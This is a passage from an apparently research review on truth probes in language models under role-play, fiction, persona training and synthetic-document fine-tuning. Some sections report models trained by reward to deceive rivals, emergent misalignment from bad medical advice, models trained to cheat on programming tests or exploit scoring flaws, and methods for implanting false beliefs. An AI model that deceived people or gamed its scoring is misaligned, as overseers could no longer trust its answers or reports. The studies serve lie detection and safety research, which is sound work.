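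The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4-billion one. Smaller models also make less use of their context, so size alone may not be the reason. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day result in Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. They couldn't test the consciousness conversation on that model, because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly even with no conversation in the prompt.

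The conversations could also change the effect of steering, which means shifting a model's activations to influence what it writes. Shifting Gemma's activations along one direction just before it answered made "Yes" more likely when there was no conversation, but less likely after the chakra conversation. The consciousness conversation did not reverse the effect, so a reversed margin doesn't guarantee that the effect of steering will reverse too.

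### Why stories had less effect than role-play

Lampinen and colleagues also tested two conversations in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model provides one. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the margin on related questions. A story in which a language model also named Gemma becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but much less than the role-played conversations did.

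Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts less to a story because it is openly a pretence. But the game of opposite day is also openly a pretence, and it reversed the direction found by their first probe. The difference may be that the game is still going on when the next question arrives, while the story has finished.

Another explanation is that the margin depends on who is speaking. After the story, Gemma answers as the assistant who wrote it, and an author who has just invented a civilisation inside the sun would still say nobody lives there. After the chakra conversation, the speaker is still the self-declared god. The best evidence is the argument between two copies, because both positions are in the context after the first few turns, yet the margin follows the position of whichever copy is speaking. The story about a model called Gemma also fits, since its main character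 is nearly the same as the speaker.

If the speaker is what matters, the small effect of stories is not evidence against the first view. What is true for the role is the same as what is true in the world when the role is an assistant answering questions about the sun. To test whether stories change what a model represents as true, researchers would have to read its activations inside the story, for instance when a character mentions the weather in the sun's core.

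Other differences between the conversations and the stories could also matter. In the conversations, the model makes its claims over many turns, while each story is a single long reply. The questions also differ, and Gemma probably has firmer knowledge about the inside of the sun than about chakras, where it started at 77.8%. There were only two stories and a handful of conversations. The question sets may also have been small, since the percentages in the table would fit sets of 22 questions about consciousness and 18 about chakras. A better comparison would present the chakra transcript twice, once as Gemma's own conversation and once as a short story the user had requested, and ask the same questions after each.

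### A changed meaning or a missed direction

A reversed margin can mean that the direction represented truth about the world before the conversation and truth within the role afterwards. But the probe may also have found a direction that represented something else from the start, such as what the current speaker would accept. In that case, a different direction might have represented truth about the world throughout.

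The truth direction a probe finds can change even when the prompt has no frame. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" The question doesn't change the facts, but probes trained with and without it pointed in very different directions. Probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned. Probes trained on bare statements were also tested on statements that followed the question. For simple facts about cities, they still worked in most layers. For arithmetic, they failed in the layers where they had first begun to work on bare statements.

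Poulis and colleagues also found that the result can depend on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Boston is in the United States" almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. By the middle layers, it ranked them correctly. A reversal in a single layer can therefore reflect an early stage of processing. Lampinen and colleagues avoid this problem because their result held across many layers.

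Asking whether statements were correct before presenting them sometimes made probes generalize better. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to simple facts when the prompt included this question, but not when the statements stood alone. The general truth direction was easier to find with the question than without it, so a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that no such direction exists.

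### When two labels agree on every example

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how a probe's output can reverse even though the truth can still be read from the same activations. In a game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials would receive the same labels whether it was meant to detect the true bit or the prescribed answer.

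With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Jayabahu scores the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen example with the label outscores a randomly chosen one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the order is completely reversed. For a probe trained on allies and tested on rivals,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}+\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1.$$

A probe that scores near zero for truth therefore scores nearly perfectly for the prescribed answer. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive rivals every time, the probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for truth. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations.

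The comparison isn't entirely even, because the second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones with rivals. The prompt also states the bit, so the second probe may just be reading a stored copy of it. A role-play about chakras is a harder case because it doesn't state the facts it contradicts.

Jayabahu also warns against training a new probe for each condition and comparing the scores. Across 14 versions of the instructions for Llama-3.1-8B, newly trained probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals, while a single probe, trained once and kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Poulis and colleagues' comparison of directions across prompts could have this problem, while Lampinen and colleagues kept one probe fixed throughout each conversation.

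A fixed probe can still have learned the wrong label. The opposite-day examples rule out one confusion in Lampinen and colleagues' training data, but they leave another:

| Material | The factual answer is the one called for | The speaker takes the factual answer to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | yes | yes |
| Opposite day | no | yes |
| Chakra role-play | no | no |

The probe was trained only on the first two kinds of material. In both, what the speaker takes to be true matches what is true in the world, because somebody playing opposite day still knows the real answers. The probe could have learned either one, and the two differ in the chakra conversation. This explanation fits the swings in the two-sided argument, though Lampinen and colleagues did not test it.

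### Which standard a general direction follows

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), whose paper *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* is the source of the earlier comparison of true and false claims about Peter Pan and Captain America, also tested claims in a setting where the user expects falsehoods. The prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed by a true or false statement as the reply. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on ordinary truths scored an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these replies, and probes trained on these replies scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. A single probe trained on all the data did well in every setting, and Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists even though the separately trained probes did not recover it.

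But this doesn't show that a direction for world truth still works after the dishonest prompt, because Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie in this setting, since it goes against what the user asked for. The combined probe therefore had to score true statements high in ordinary text and low after the dishonest prompt, so its direction tracks honesty by the standard of the conversation. That is closer to truth in the frame than to world truth. Measured against world truth, the 0.55 would become 0.45, still close to chance. The 0.28 would become 0.72, which suggests that some information about world truth carries over between the two settings.

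*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) compares activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B while the models judge statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. In Ying and colleagues' summary, probes predict the answer the model was instructed to give rather than whether the statement is true.

They propose that truth directions form a spectrum, from ones that separate true from false in every domain to ones that do so in only one. To test this, they found directions that worked in every domain, removed them from the activations and searched again. They removed five directions shared by all domains, three shared by definitions, facts, logic and fiction, and six shared by all of those except logic. The remaining activations still contained directions that separated true from false in one domain and were close to chance in the others. By this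 measure, fictional truth overlaps heavily with factual truth but is partly distinct, which supports the moderate version of the third view.

Training a model to be an assistant also changes how these directions relate. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on replies in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The probes scored 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. A direction found in a base model may therefore be a poor guide to the chatbot built from it.

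### World truth during role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked directly whether a probe can still find world truth while a model plays a character who rejects it. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, one of which was Gemma 3 27B. The models played 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Ptolemaic astronomer. Five came from fiction or a counterfactual: a wizard from Harry Potter, a citizen of Star Trek's Federation, a patriot from the Wakanda of *Black Panther*, a Party member from Orwell's *1984*, and a character from a world where the Nazis won the war. For example, the Party member had to say whether British law permits only one political party.

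Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on pairs of replies to the same question. The model gave the factual reply as an ordinary assistant and the false one in character. If each reply keeps its original prompt, a probe can succeed by picking up on differences between the prompts, so they also tested the probes with both replies placed after the character's prompt. Many of the probes failed to separate true from false replies, especially in this stricter version.

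To find out what those probes had learned instead, they built three further tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually goes with it:

- In the first, earlier examples contain wrong answers because a scoring rule rewards them, which makes a wrong answer the likelier continuation.
- In the second, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as a Nora who thinks that 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to state it.
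- In the third, the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the incorrect one follows it.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. This probe passed all three tests and separated true from false replies given in character better than any of the others.

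This is the best evidence that world truth can remain readable in a model while it plays a role. One of the models was Gemma 3 27B, in which Lampinen and colleagues saw the margin reverse, so their probe may have missed a direction that still separated true statements from false ones. But the settings differ. Von Klinski and colleagues used a short description of the character and a single reply, and a long conversation might change the model's representations more. Running the von Klinski probe on the chakra conversation would test this.

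It is also unclear whether the new probe detects world truth or only the ordinary assistant's view. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the model says when it speaks as a helpful assistant, and they discarded questions on which that answer was wrong, so the assistant's view and world truth always agree in their data. A defender of the first view could say that the assistant is one more role, whose standard of truth stays readable while the model plays another. Separating the two would require questions that the assistant reliably gets wrong.

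A truth direction that stays readable may also have little influence on what a model writes. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B along different truth directions while it chose between right and wrong answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of material raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the general direction may have lowered it because that direction mixes factual truth and agreement with the user.

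## Whether training inside a frame changes belief outside it

A frame in a prompt lasts only as long as the conversation, and so does any reversal it causes along the truth direction. But training changes the model's weights, which affect every later conversation. A model trained to speak as Charles Darwin might assert that light travels through an invisible aether only while it plays Darwin, or it might also make the claim in its ordinary answers.

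A model can state a false claim, defend it when a user objects, reason from it when answering another question, and represent it as true in its activations. It can also do some of these without the others. For example, a model that role-plays well enough could do the first three while representing the claim as false. "Belief" below is shorthand for doing several of these things.

### Characters from history

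Sturgeon and colleagues chose historical characters because nobody really knows what a fictional one like Voldemort takes to be true about most subjects. It is easier to find out what educated people believed in 1882, and current models reliably know the modern answer. The study covers 15 personas: ten real people and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, a language model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories. Four of the categories look like this for Darwin:

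| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | A luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, which differ only in whether the character would accept them.

Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in four ways. The lightest was a system prompt describing the character. Another placed up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt without naming the person. A third fine-tuned models on 300 replies written in character. The heaviest, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to favor replies that follow the description over the model's own out-of-character replies, then trains it on self-descriptions written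 as the character.

For comparison, they trained other models on bad medical advice. Such training tends to make a model misbehave far outside medicine, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

They trained their probe on Marks and Tegmark's plain factual statements and rescaled its output so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. To test whether a model would defend a claim, they wrote the claim into its previous reply and had the user respond, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." To test reasoning, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depends on the claim. Another language model judged the replies.

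| Training | Model | Change in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 replies in character | Llama-3.3-70B | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| 300 replies in character | Qwen3-8B | +0.04 | 17.3% | 26.4% |
| Open Character Training | Llama-3.3-70B | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Open Character Training | Qwen3-8B | +0.09 | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Bad medical advice | Llama-3.3-70B | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |
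| Bad medical advice | Qwen3-8B | +0.15 | 43% | n/a |

After ordinary persona training, the Llama model identified itself as the character in 98.4% of its replies when asked who it was, but the character's false beliefs moved only a twentieth of the way from false to true.

The character's modesty may contribute to the low rate of defence, but it can't be the whole explanation. The prompt for Darwin describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and in one exchange the model withdraws the aether claim while still in character, explaining that he is no physicist. But the fine-tuned Llama models defended 64.9% of claims that are true today and that the character would accept, compared with only 0.5% of false claims that the character would reject. Whether a model defends a claim therefore seems to depend both on whether it is true and on whether the character would accept it.

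Open Character Training had a larger effect. On Llama, it raised the scores of the character's false beliefs and lowered the scores of modern truths that the character's era rejected. The trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested the models from both kinds of character training with the persona's prompt still in place, so the results measure how far claims moved inside the role. The small shift from ordinary persona training is therefore more striking, since we would expect an even smaller one without the prompt. Open Character Training produced a larger shift, but we don't know whether it would persist outside the role. The models trained on bad medical advice had no character prompt, so their shift is better evidence of a change in ordinary use.

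Berczi, Kim and colleagues report in *Personascope* that in models that readily take on personas, including Llama-3.3-70B, a two-sentence system prompt can produce a persona at least as deep as fine-tuning does. This doesn't fit well with the idea that effects deepen steadily from light methods to heavy ones, though they may be measuring a different kind of depth.

### What the misaligned models defended

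The bad medical advice came from the assistant, with no story or character around it. In Llama, statements denying historical atrocities and statements praising the people responsible moved furthest towards the true end, by 0.29 and 0.27, while ordinary factual errors moved by 0.01. Some of the statements that moved furthest are partly value judgements, such as one calling a dictator a visionary leader, so the shift may reflect a change in what the model approves of as well as in what it represents as fact.

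The amount of training doesn't explain the difference from persona training. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 examples of either kind, using Ada Lovelace as the character, the probe score rose by 0.17 for her false beliefs and 0.44 for the falsehoods about atrocities. The Lovelace model defended 3.3% of the claims, while the misaligned model defended 45.8%.

Defending a claim is weak evidence that a model represents it as true. The misaligned models defended and reasoned from false claims in every category, including ordinary factual errors whose probe scores had hardly changed. They may have become less willing to back down, but that can't explain why they defended falsehoods more often than truths (56% versus 35% for Llama).

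### How much the probe results depend on the probe

Sturgeon and colleagues point out that outdated science is unusually plausible for a set of falsehoods, which could raise its scores if their probe partly tracks likelihood. The results in Llama support this concern. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 after persona training, which had added only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement.

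The figures for Open Character Training are also not quite comparable with the others in the table. They are the shift in claims the character would accept minus the shift in false claims it would reject. The Llama figure of 0.12 comes from layer 30, but the original probe, trained on plain text, was no better than chance in layers 24 to 30 when statements appeared in chat format. In layer 56, where the probe worked well, the equivalent figure was 0.20, while ordinary persona training had almost no effect.

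Even in layer 56, the size of the shift depends on the measurement method. It was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 with the original direction but recalculated positions for true and false statements along it. All three are positive, and most of the shift remained after removing the direction that separates claims the characters would accept from ones they would reject. The result for the misaligned models is more robust, because the original probe showed a larger shift than the retrained one.

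Unrelated text had an effect here too. Biographical facts in the prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, but the scores of the character's false beliefs fell less than those of other falsehoods. On Llama, neutral facts about subjects like Antarctica produced a gap nearly 40% as large, and facts about the wrong historical figures produced one about three quarters as large. On Qwen, only facts about the right figure produced the gap.

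The probe scores partly predict behaviour. The persona-trained Llama models defended statements about 7% of the time when the probe score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above.

### Documents that take a falsehood for granted

Persona training attaches a speaker to every claim, whereas *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) mostly studies text that presents false claims as plain fact. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all assume a false claim, and a second model then learns to predict those documents. For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

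One of their 24 claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Others ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer's decision not to join a new league, to egregious claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. To test whether Llama-3.3-70B would use a claim without being asked about it directly, they gave it tasks like writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns.

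The model trained on documents passed most of these tests, except on some of the egregious claims. Convincing system prompts also changed the model's answers to indirect questions, but the model often abandoned the claims under pressure.

Standard truth probes did not show this difference. After either the prompt or the training, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. A probe can therefore classify a claim as true even when the model easily abandons it.

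This effect is larger than the one Sturgeon and colleagues found for prompts, and the content of the prompts may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues used prompts meant to convince the model that a claim was true of the world, while Sturgeon and colleagues used prompts that described someone who would accept the claim. We would expect this difference if a model represents what is true in the world separately from what a character accepts. The two studies also used different statements and probes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

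In a harder test, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 more that they had not trained it on. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes still identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones: all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier news.

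Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes relied partly on a feature that responds to hypothetical scenarios. They suggest that the model may represent implanted claims somewhat like hypotheticals, which would mean that training left a trace of a frame even though the documents had none. They also give a more ordinary explanation for the probe's success. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probe may have picked up on that.

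The model learned the claims about equally well whether the documents attributed them to respected real people and institutions, to invented ones, or to no one. Invented names alone evidently did not make the model treat the text as fiction.

### A label and an instruction to pretend

Slocum and colleagues also marked the training documents as false, which weakened the implanted belief only for egregious claims. However, training the model to pretend that a claim was true kept the claim out of its normal answers. The difference may seem odd, since both methods present the claim as untrue.

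A simple calculation, which is not from their paper, illustrates one way this could happen. Let $-p$ be the log-odds that a model gives a claim before training, so $p$ is large for an egregious claim. Suppose a marker, such as a label or an instruction, already raises these log-odds by $k$ because the model has learned what kind of text follows it. Training then raises the log-odds in marked documents to $T$.

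If every document about the claim has the marker, nothing in the data shows whether the increase belongs to the claim or to the combination of claim and marker. Suppose the model splits it equally. The log-odds without the marker are then

$$z_{\text{outside}}=-p+\frac{T+p-k}{2}=\frac{T-p-k}{2}.$$

The model will favour the claim outside the frame if $p+k$ is less than $T$. With $T=4$ and some invented values, the results are:

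| Claim and marker | $p$ | $k$ | Probability outside the frame, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible, labelled false | 1 | 0 | 27% | 82% |
| Egregious, labelled false | 6 | 0 | 0.2% | 27% |
| Plausible, instruction to pretend | 1 | 4 | 27% | 38% |

Labeling a document as false does little to raise the probability a model assigns to hundreds of words insisting on the claim. Training has to supply almost all of that increase, and some of it spreads to contexts without the label. An instruction to pretend leaves little for training to change, because a chat model can already follow it and assigns the claim a high probability as soon as the instruction appears. The label does keep the model from believing egregious claims, because its existing knowledge is strong enough to outweigh what spreads.

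If this explanation is right, frames familiar from a model's earlier training should reduce belief more than bare denials do. Informal experiments by gabeorosan, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, fit this prediction. Stating that the document was false had little effect, but attributing it to a known fiction author or having a credible expert call its claims false significantly reduced the model's belief in them.

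The wording of the documents also matters. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents saying that Qwen3 believes X "even though X is false". The model then acted as if it believed X when the system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. The documents never assert X, so training on them mainly rewards learning what a character believes.

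An essay on the same forum, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, argues that current tests can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing it. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, since a model may refuse to role-play those. By that standard, the weaker effect in Qwen3 looks more like role-play than belief.

### Training a model to accept whatever a frame states

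In the illustration, a claim spreads because the training data never separates it from its marker. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used data that separates the two. They wanted a single model that would believe anything inside a special tag in the prompt. They trained models on documents about thousands of false claims, each document preceded by a prompt with the claim in the tag, and also included documents with true facts in the tag. In further examples, where the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant to the user's request, they trained the models to answer as the original model would.

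They tested Qwen3-8B on claims it had not trained on, counting an answer only if it followed the claim without mentioning the tag or prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims, and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user pushed back, the model was more likely to abandon a claim than models that had each trained on documents about a single claim.

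Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to produce, then looked for words like "false" and "wrong". These words were prominent in the original model when the tag held a false claim, but in the trained model they were no more prominent for false claims than for true ones. This result doesn't prove that the trained model represents the false claims as true, but it suggests that the model wasn't affirming them in its output while representing them internally as false.

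This is perhaps the clearest case of a model learning a general rule for what is true in a frame, since the rule worked for claims that were new to the model. The rule's effect also spread somewhat beyond the frame. When a false statement appeared in the system prompt without the tag, words like "false" were less prominent in the trained models than in the original.

### Whether models still tell real things from fictional ones

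A frame could also leak by blurring the line between fiction and reality in general. Sutradhar and Roger tested this with prompts of the form "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is". Let $p(e)$ be the probability that a model continues with "real" instead of "fictional" for an entity $e$, averaged over several wordings and system prompts. Their measure is

$$\text{separation}=\frac{1}{24}\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{real}}p(e)-\frac{1}{24}\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{fictional}}p(e),$$

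where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the model doesn't distinguish the two groups at all. They ran it with well-known fictional things and with names invented for the test. The model trained with the tag kept most of its ability to tell real from fictional, while models trained on documents about a single claim lost much of theirs.

In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents describing an AI system with unusual habits, such as promoting itself or cheating on programming tests. The documents mentioned invented companies and products, which the models learned to treat as real. The models also became more likely to treat unrelated fictional things as real, an effect Nutter and colleagues call reality drift.

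They compared two ways of training. The usual one trains the finished chat model directly. The other, which they call grafting, trains the base model on the documents and then adds the resulting change in weights to the chat model. The results for Qwen3-14B, with separation in percentage points, were:

| Model | Harry Potter is real | Tyrell Corporation is real | Separation from known fiction | Separation from made-up names |
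|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 3% | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| Trained directly | 55% | 53% | 38.6 | 31.4 |
| Grafted | 25% | 18% | 63.0 | 69.7 |

Llama-3.3-70B's separation from known fiction fell from 86.5 to 50.3 points with direct training, but only to 81.2 with grafting. Nutter and colleagues suspect that direct training interferes with what the model learned when it became a chatbot.

Even a meaningless marker helped here. With the same arbitrary tag before every document, the directly trained model's average probability that known fictional things are real fell from 51.7% to 25.7%, and for made-up names it fell from 58.8% to 27.7%. The model also showed the intended habits less, by 12.8 points on the study's scale. Both effects would make sense if the model tied the documents' content to the tag, so that less of it spread to other prompts.

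In Qwen3-14B, the gap between probe scores for real and made-up things narrowed from 30.0 to 9.7 points after direct training, mostly because the score for real things fell from 76% to 60%. The score for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. This suggests that real things came to seem less real, although the model's answers suggest that invented things came to seem real. It is therefore unclear whether the model represents fiction as fact or has mainly become worse at answering this type of question.

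### How far fine-tuning can stand in for pretraining

Experiments that train a model on a single claim probably exaggerate how much a story would change what the model represents as true of the world. Training on 40,000 documents about cake temperatures, for example, is weak evidence of how novels affect a model, because those documents imitate factual writing and all agree with one another. Pretraining data contains Holmes stories, but also reviews of them, biographies of Conan Doyle and factual descriptions of London, so a model has many chances to learn that Holmes's address is part of the fiction.

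The timing of the training probably contributes to the same effect. A model encounters fiction in pretraining, before developers turn it into a chatbot. Grafting imitates this order and caused less confusion between fiction and reality than direct training did. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* also describes work in which researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, exploiting flaws in how its tasks are scored. The base model became more likely to exploit such flaws itself. The effect was weaker after basic chat training, but it persisted.

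Sutradhar and Roger's experiment is a better comparison for a library of fiction, because it covers thousands of separate claims and teaches a general way of handling them. But every prompt stated the false claim in a clearly marked place, whereas a reader of a novel has to work out its premises from the text, often over many pages.

Fine-tuning experiments are least informative about where a truth direction comes from, because the models already had one. Training could only move claims along it or rotate it. In Ravfogel and colleagues' small models, by contrast, the direction formed only after the models had learned the facts. The fine-tuned models had also already learned, presumably from framed text in pretraining, what it means to pretend and that certain authors write fiction. The frames that worked best in these experiments may therefore have worked because of the fiction in the models'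 pretraining data.

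## How a search without labels chooses a direction

Which kind of truth a search without labels finds depends on the rule it applies to candidate directions and on how strongly the model encodes each feature that satisfies the rule. Truth in a story satisfies the usual rule nearly as well as truth about the world does, so the result depends mostly on which of the two the model encodes more strongly.

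### CCS step by step

CCS starts with questions that have two possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" to give $x^+$ and once by "No" to give $x^-$. The answers can also be "positive" and "negative" for a film review, or "choice 1" and "choice 2". The researcher then runs the model on both texts and records its activations at the last token, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

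The two halves of a pair differ in two ways. They end in different words, and one is true while the other is false. The difference in wording would dominate the search, so CCS tries to remove it. It computes the average activation $\mu^+$ over all the "Yes" texts and $\mu^-$ over all the "No" texts, then subtracts each average from its own group:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+)=\phi(x^+)-\mu^+,\qquad \tilde\phi(x^-)=\phi(x^-)-\mu^-.$$

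Burns and colleagues also rescaled the activations, but they consider this step less important.

A linear probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p(x)=\sigma\!\left(\theta^{T}\tilde\phi(x)+c\right).$$

Training adjusts the direction $\theta$ and the offset $c$ to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$\left[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\right]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

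The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. It is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The confidence term alone would also have a trivial solution, which is to give 0 to everything. The table shows how the two terms work together:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
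|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An undecided probe scores slightly better when it outputs 0.4 than when it outputs 0.5, because the confidence term rewards only values near 0. Later work often uses a symmetric version that also rewards values near 1.

To answer a question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$ and compares the result with 0.5. Burns and colleagues trained CCS from ten random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss.

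### Why the sign stays undetermined

The first two rows of the table have the same loss. Reversing the signs of $\theta$ and $c$ turns every probability $p$ into $1-p$, so a perfect probe for truth becomes a perfect probe for falsehood. CCS therefore sorts answers into two groups without identifying which group is true.

Burns and colleagues tried both ways of naming the groups on each test set and reported the higher accuracy, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%. Their evaluation therefore used labels, though only to choose between two options.

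They point out that logic could be used to make this choice instead. If two claims fall in different groups, one is true and the other false, so the conjunction "both are true" is false and "at least one is true" is true. Where these compound claims fall shows which group is true and which is false. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used conjunctions this way to make CCS fully unsupervised.

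Compound claims identify the true side of a direction, but not whether the direction represents truth in the world or truth in a story. In the Holmes stories, it is true that Holmes lives in Baker Street, false that he cooks in Paris, and false that he does both. The same logic applies to claims about the world, so compound claims would identify the true side of either kind of direction.

### Taking the direction of greatest variation

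The simpler search that Burns and colleagues compared with CCS uses principal component analysis, a standard way to find the directions along which data varies most. It takes the difference between the two halves of each pair,

$$d_i=\tilde\phi(x_i^+)-\tilde\phi(x_i^-),$$

and finds the direction $w$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\sum_i (w\cdot d_i)^2.$$

The direction $w$ is the first principal component. The sign of $w\cdot d_i$ determines a pair's group. Which group counts as true is again arbitrary, because $w$ and $-w$ fit equally well.

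Although this search has no explicit rule about consistency, it rewards it anyway. The variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B).$$

The two halves have positions $A$ and $B$ along a direction. The variance is large when both positions are far from the centre and on opposite sides of it. Being far from the centre resembles confidence, and being on opposite sides resembles consistency.

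Burns and colleagues had other evidence in 2022 that truth is salient, besides the near-equal accuracy of this search and CCS. CCS often worked with very few contrast pairs, and occasionally with only one, though the results then varied widely between datasets. A third method, which looked for any direction along which the differences form two tight groups, was 70.2% accurate, about the same as the other two. Burns and colleagues introduced it because variance depends on scale, and a network could store a feature as large or small numbers and behave identically if later layers compensated.

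One of their results already suggested that the outcome depends on where in the model one searches. When the prompt began with wrong answers, CCS stayed accurate in the encoder of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, but its accuracy in the decoder fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. The encoder is the part of the model that reads the question, and the decoder produces the answer.

### Which part of the loss matters

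Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested what each term of the CCS loss contributes. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model and five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. Accuracy with the consistency term stayed below 80% even when they used other methods to keep the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

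They explain this by the fact that confident outputs require large values of $\theta^{T}\tilde\phi(x)$. For a $\theta$ of fixed length, these values are largest when $\theta$ points along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. The confidence term therefore pulls CCS towards salient features, whether or not they represent truth. On film reviews, probes trained with this term alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

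The most salient direction is often the right one, but not always. This table shows how accurately single principal components of the differences sorted true from false answers:

| Material | Token read | First component | Second | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | answer | 99% | 63% | 41% |
| Cities and countries | full stop | 51% | 97% | 46% |
| Larger and smaller numbers | full stop | 56% | 52% | 94% |
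| Product reviews | full stop | 53% | 92% | 54% |
| Causes and effects | answer | 54% | 71% | 60% |

For simple facts about cities, reading activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer itself was enough to move truth from the first principal component to the second. CCS was still 98% to 99% accurate at the full stop, so it isn't interchangeable with taking the first component. Its consistency term can reject a feature that varies a lot but doesn't take opposite values in the two halves of a pair. Truth in a story does take opposite values, so the term gives no reason to reject it.

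The last row comes from COPA, a test in which the model picks the likelier cause or effect of a short described event. One item asks whether guests were gracious or went hungry after their host served them dinner. Using a method closely related to CCS, Schouten and Bloem found that the most contrast-consistent direction tracked whether an answer described something good or bad. Their second direction picked the sensible answer 70% of the time. Here sentiment varies more than fit with the described situation.

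### Truth in a story satisfies the same loss

For the question "Did London ever have a famous detective called Holmes?", a probe for world truth gives "Yes" a probability of 0 and "No" a probability of 1, while a probe for truth in the Holmes stories gives the reverse. Both have a loss of zero. The same holds for every question the stories settle, because exactly one of the two answers is true in a consistent story.

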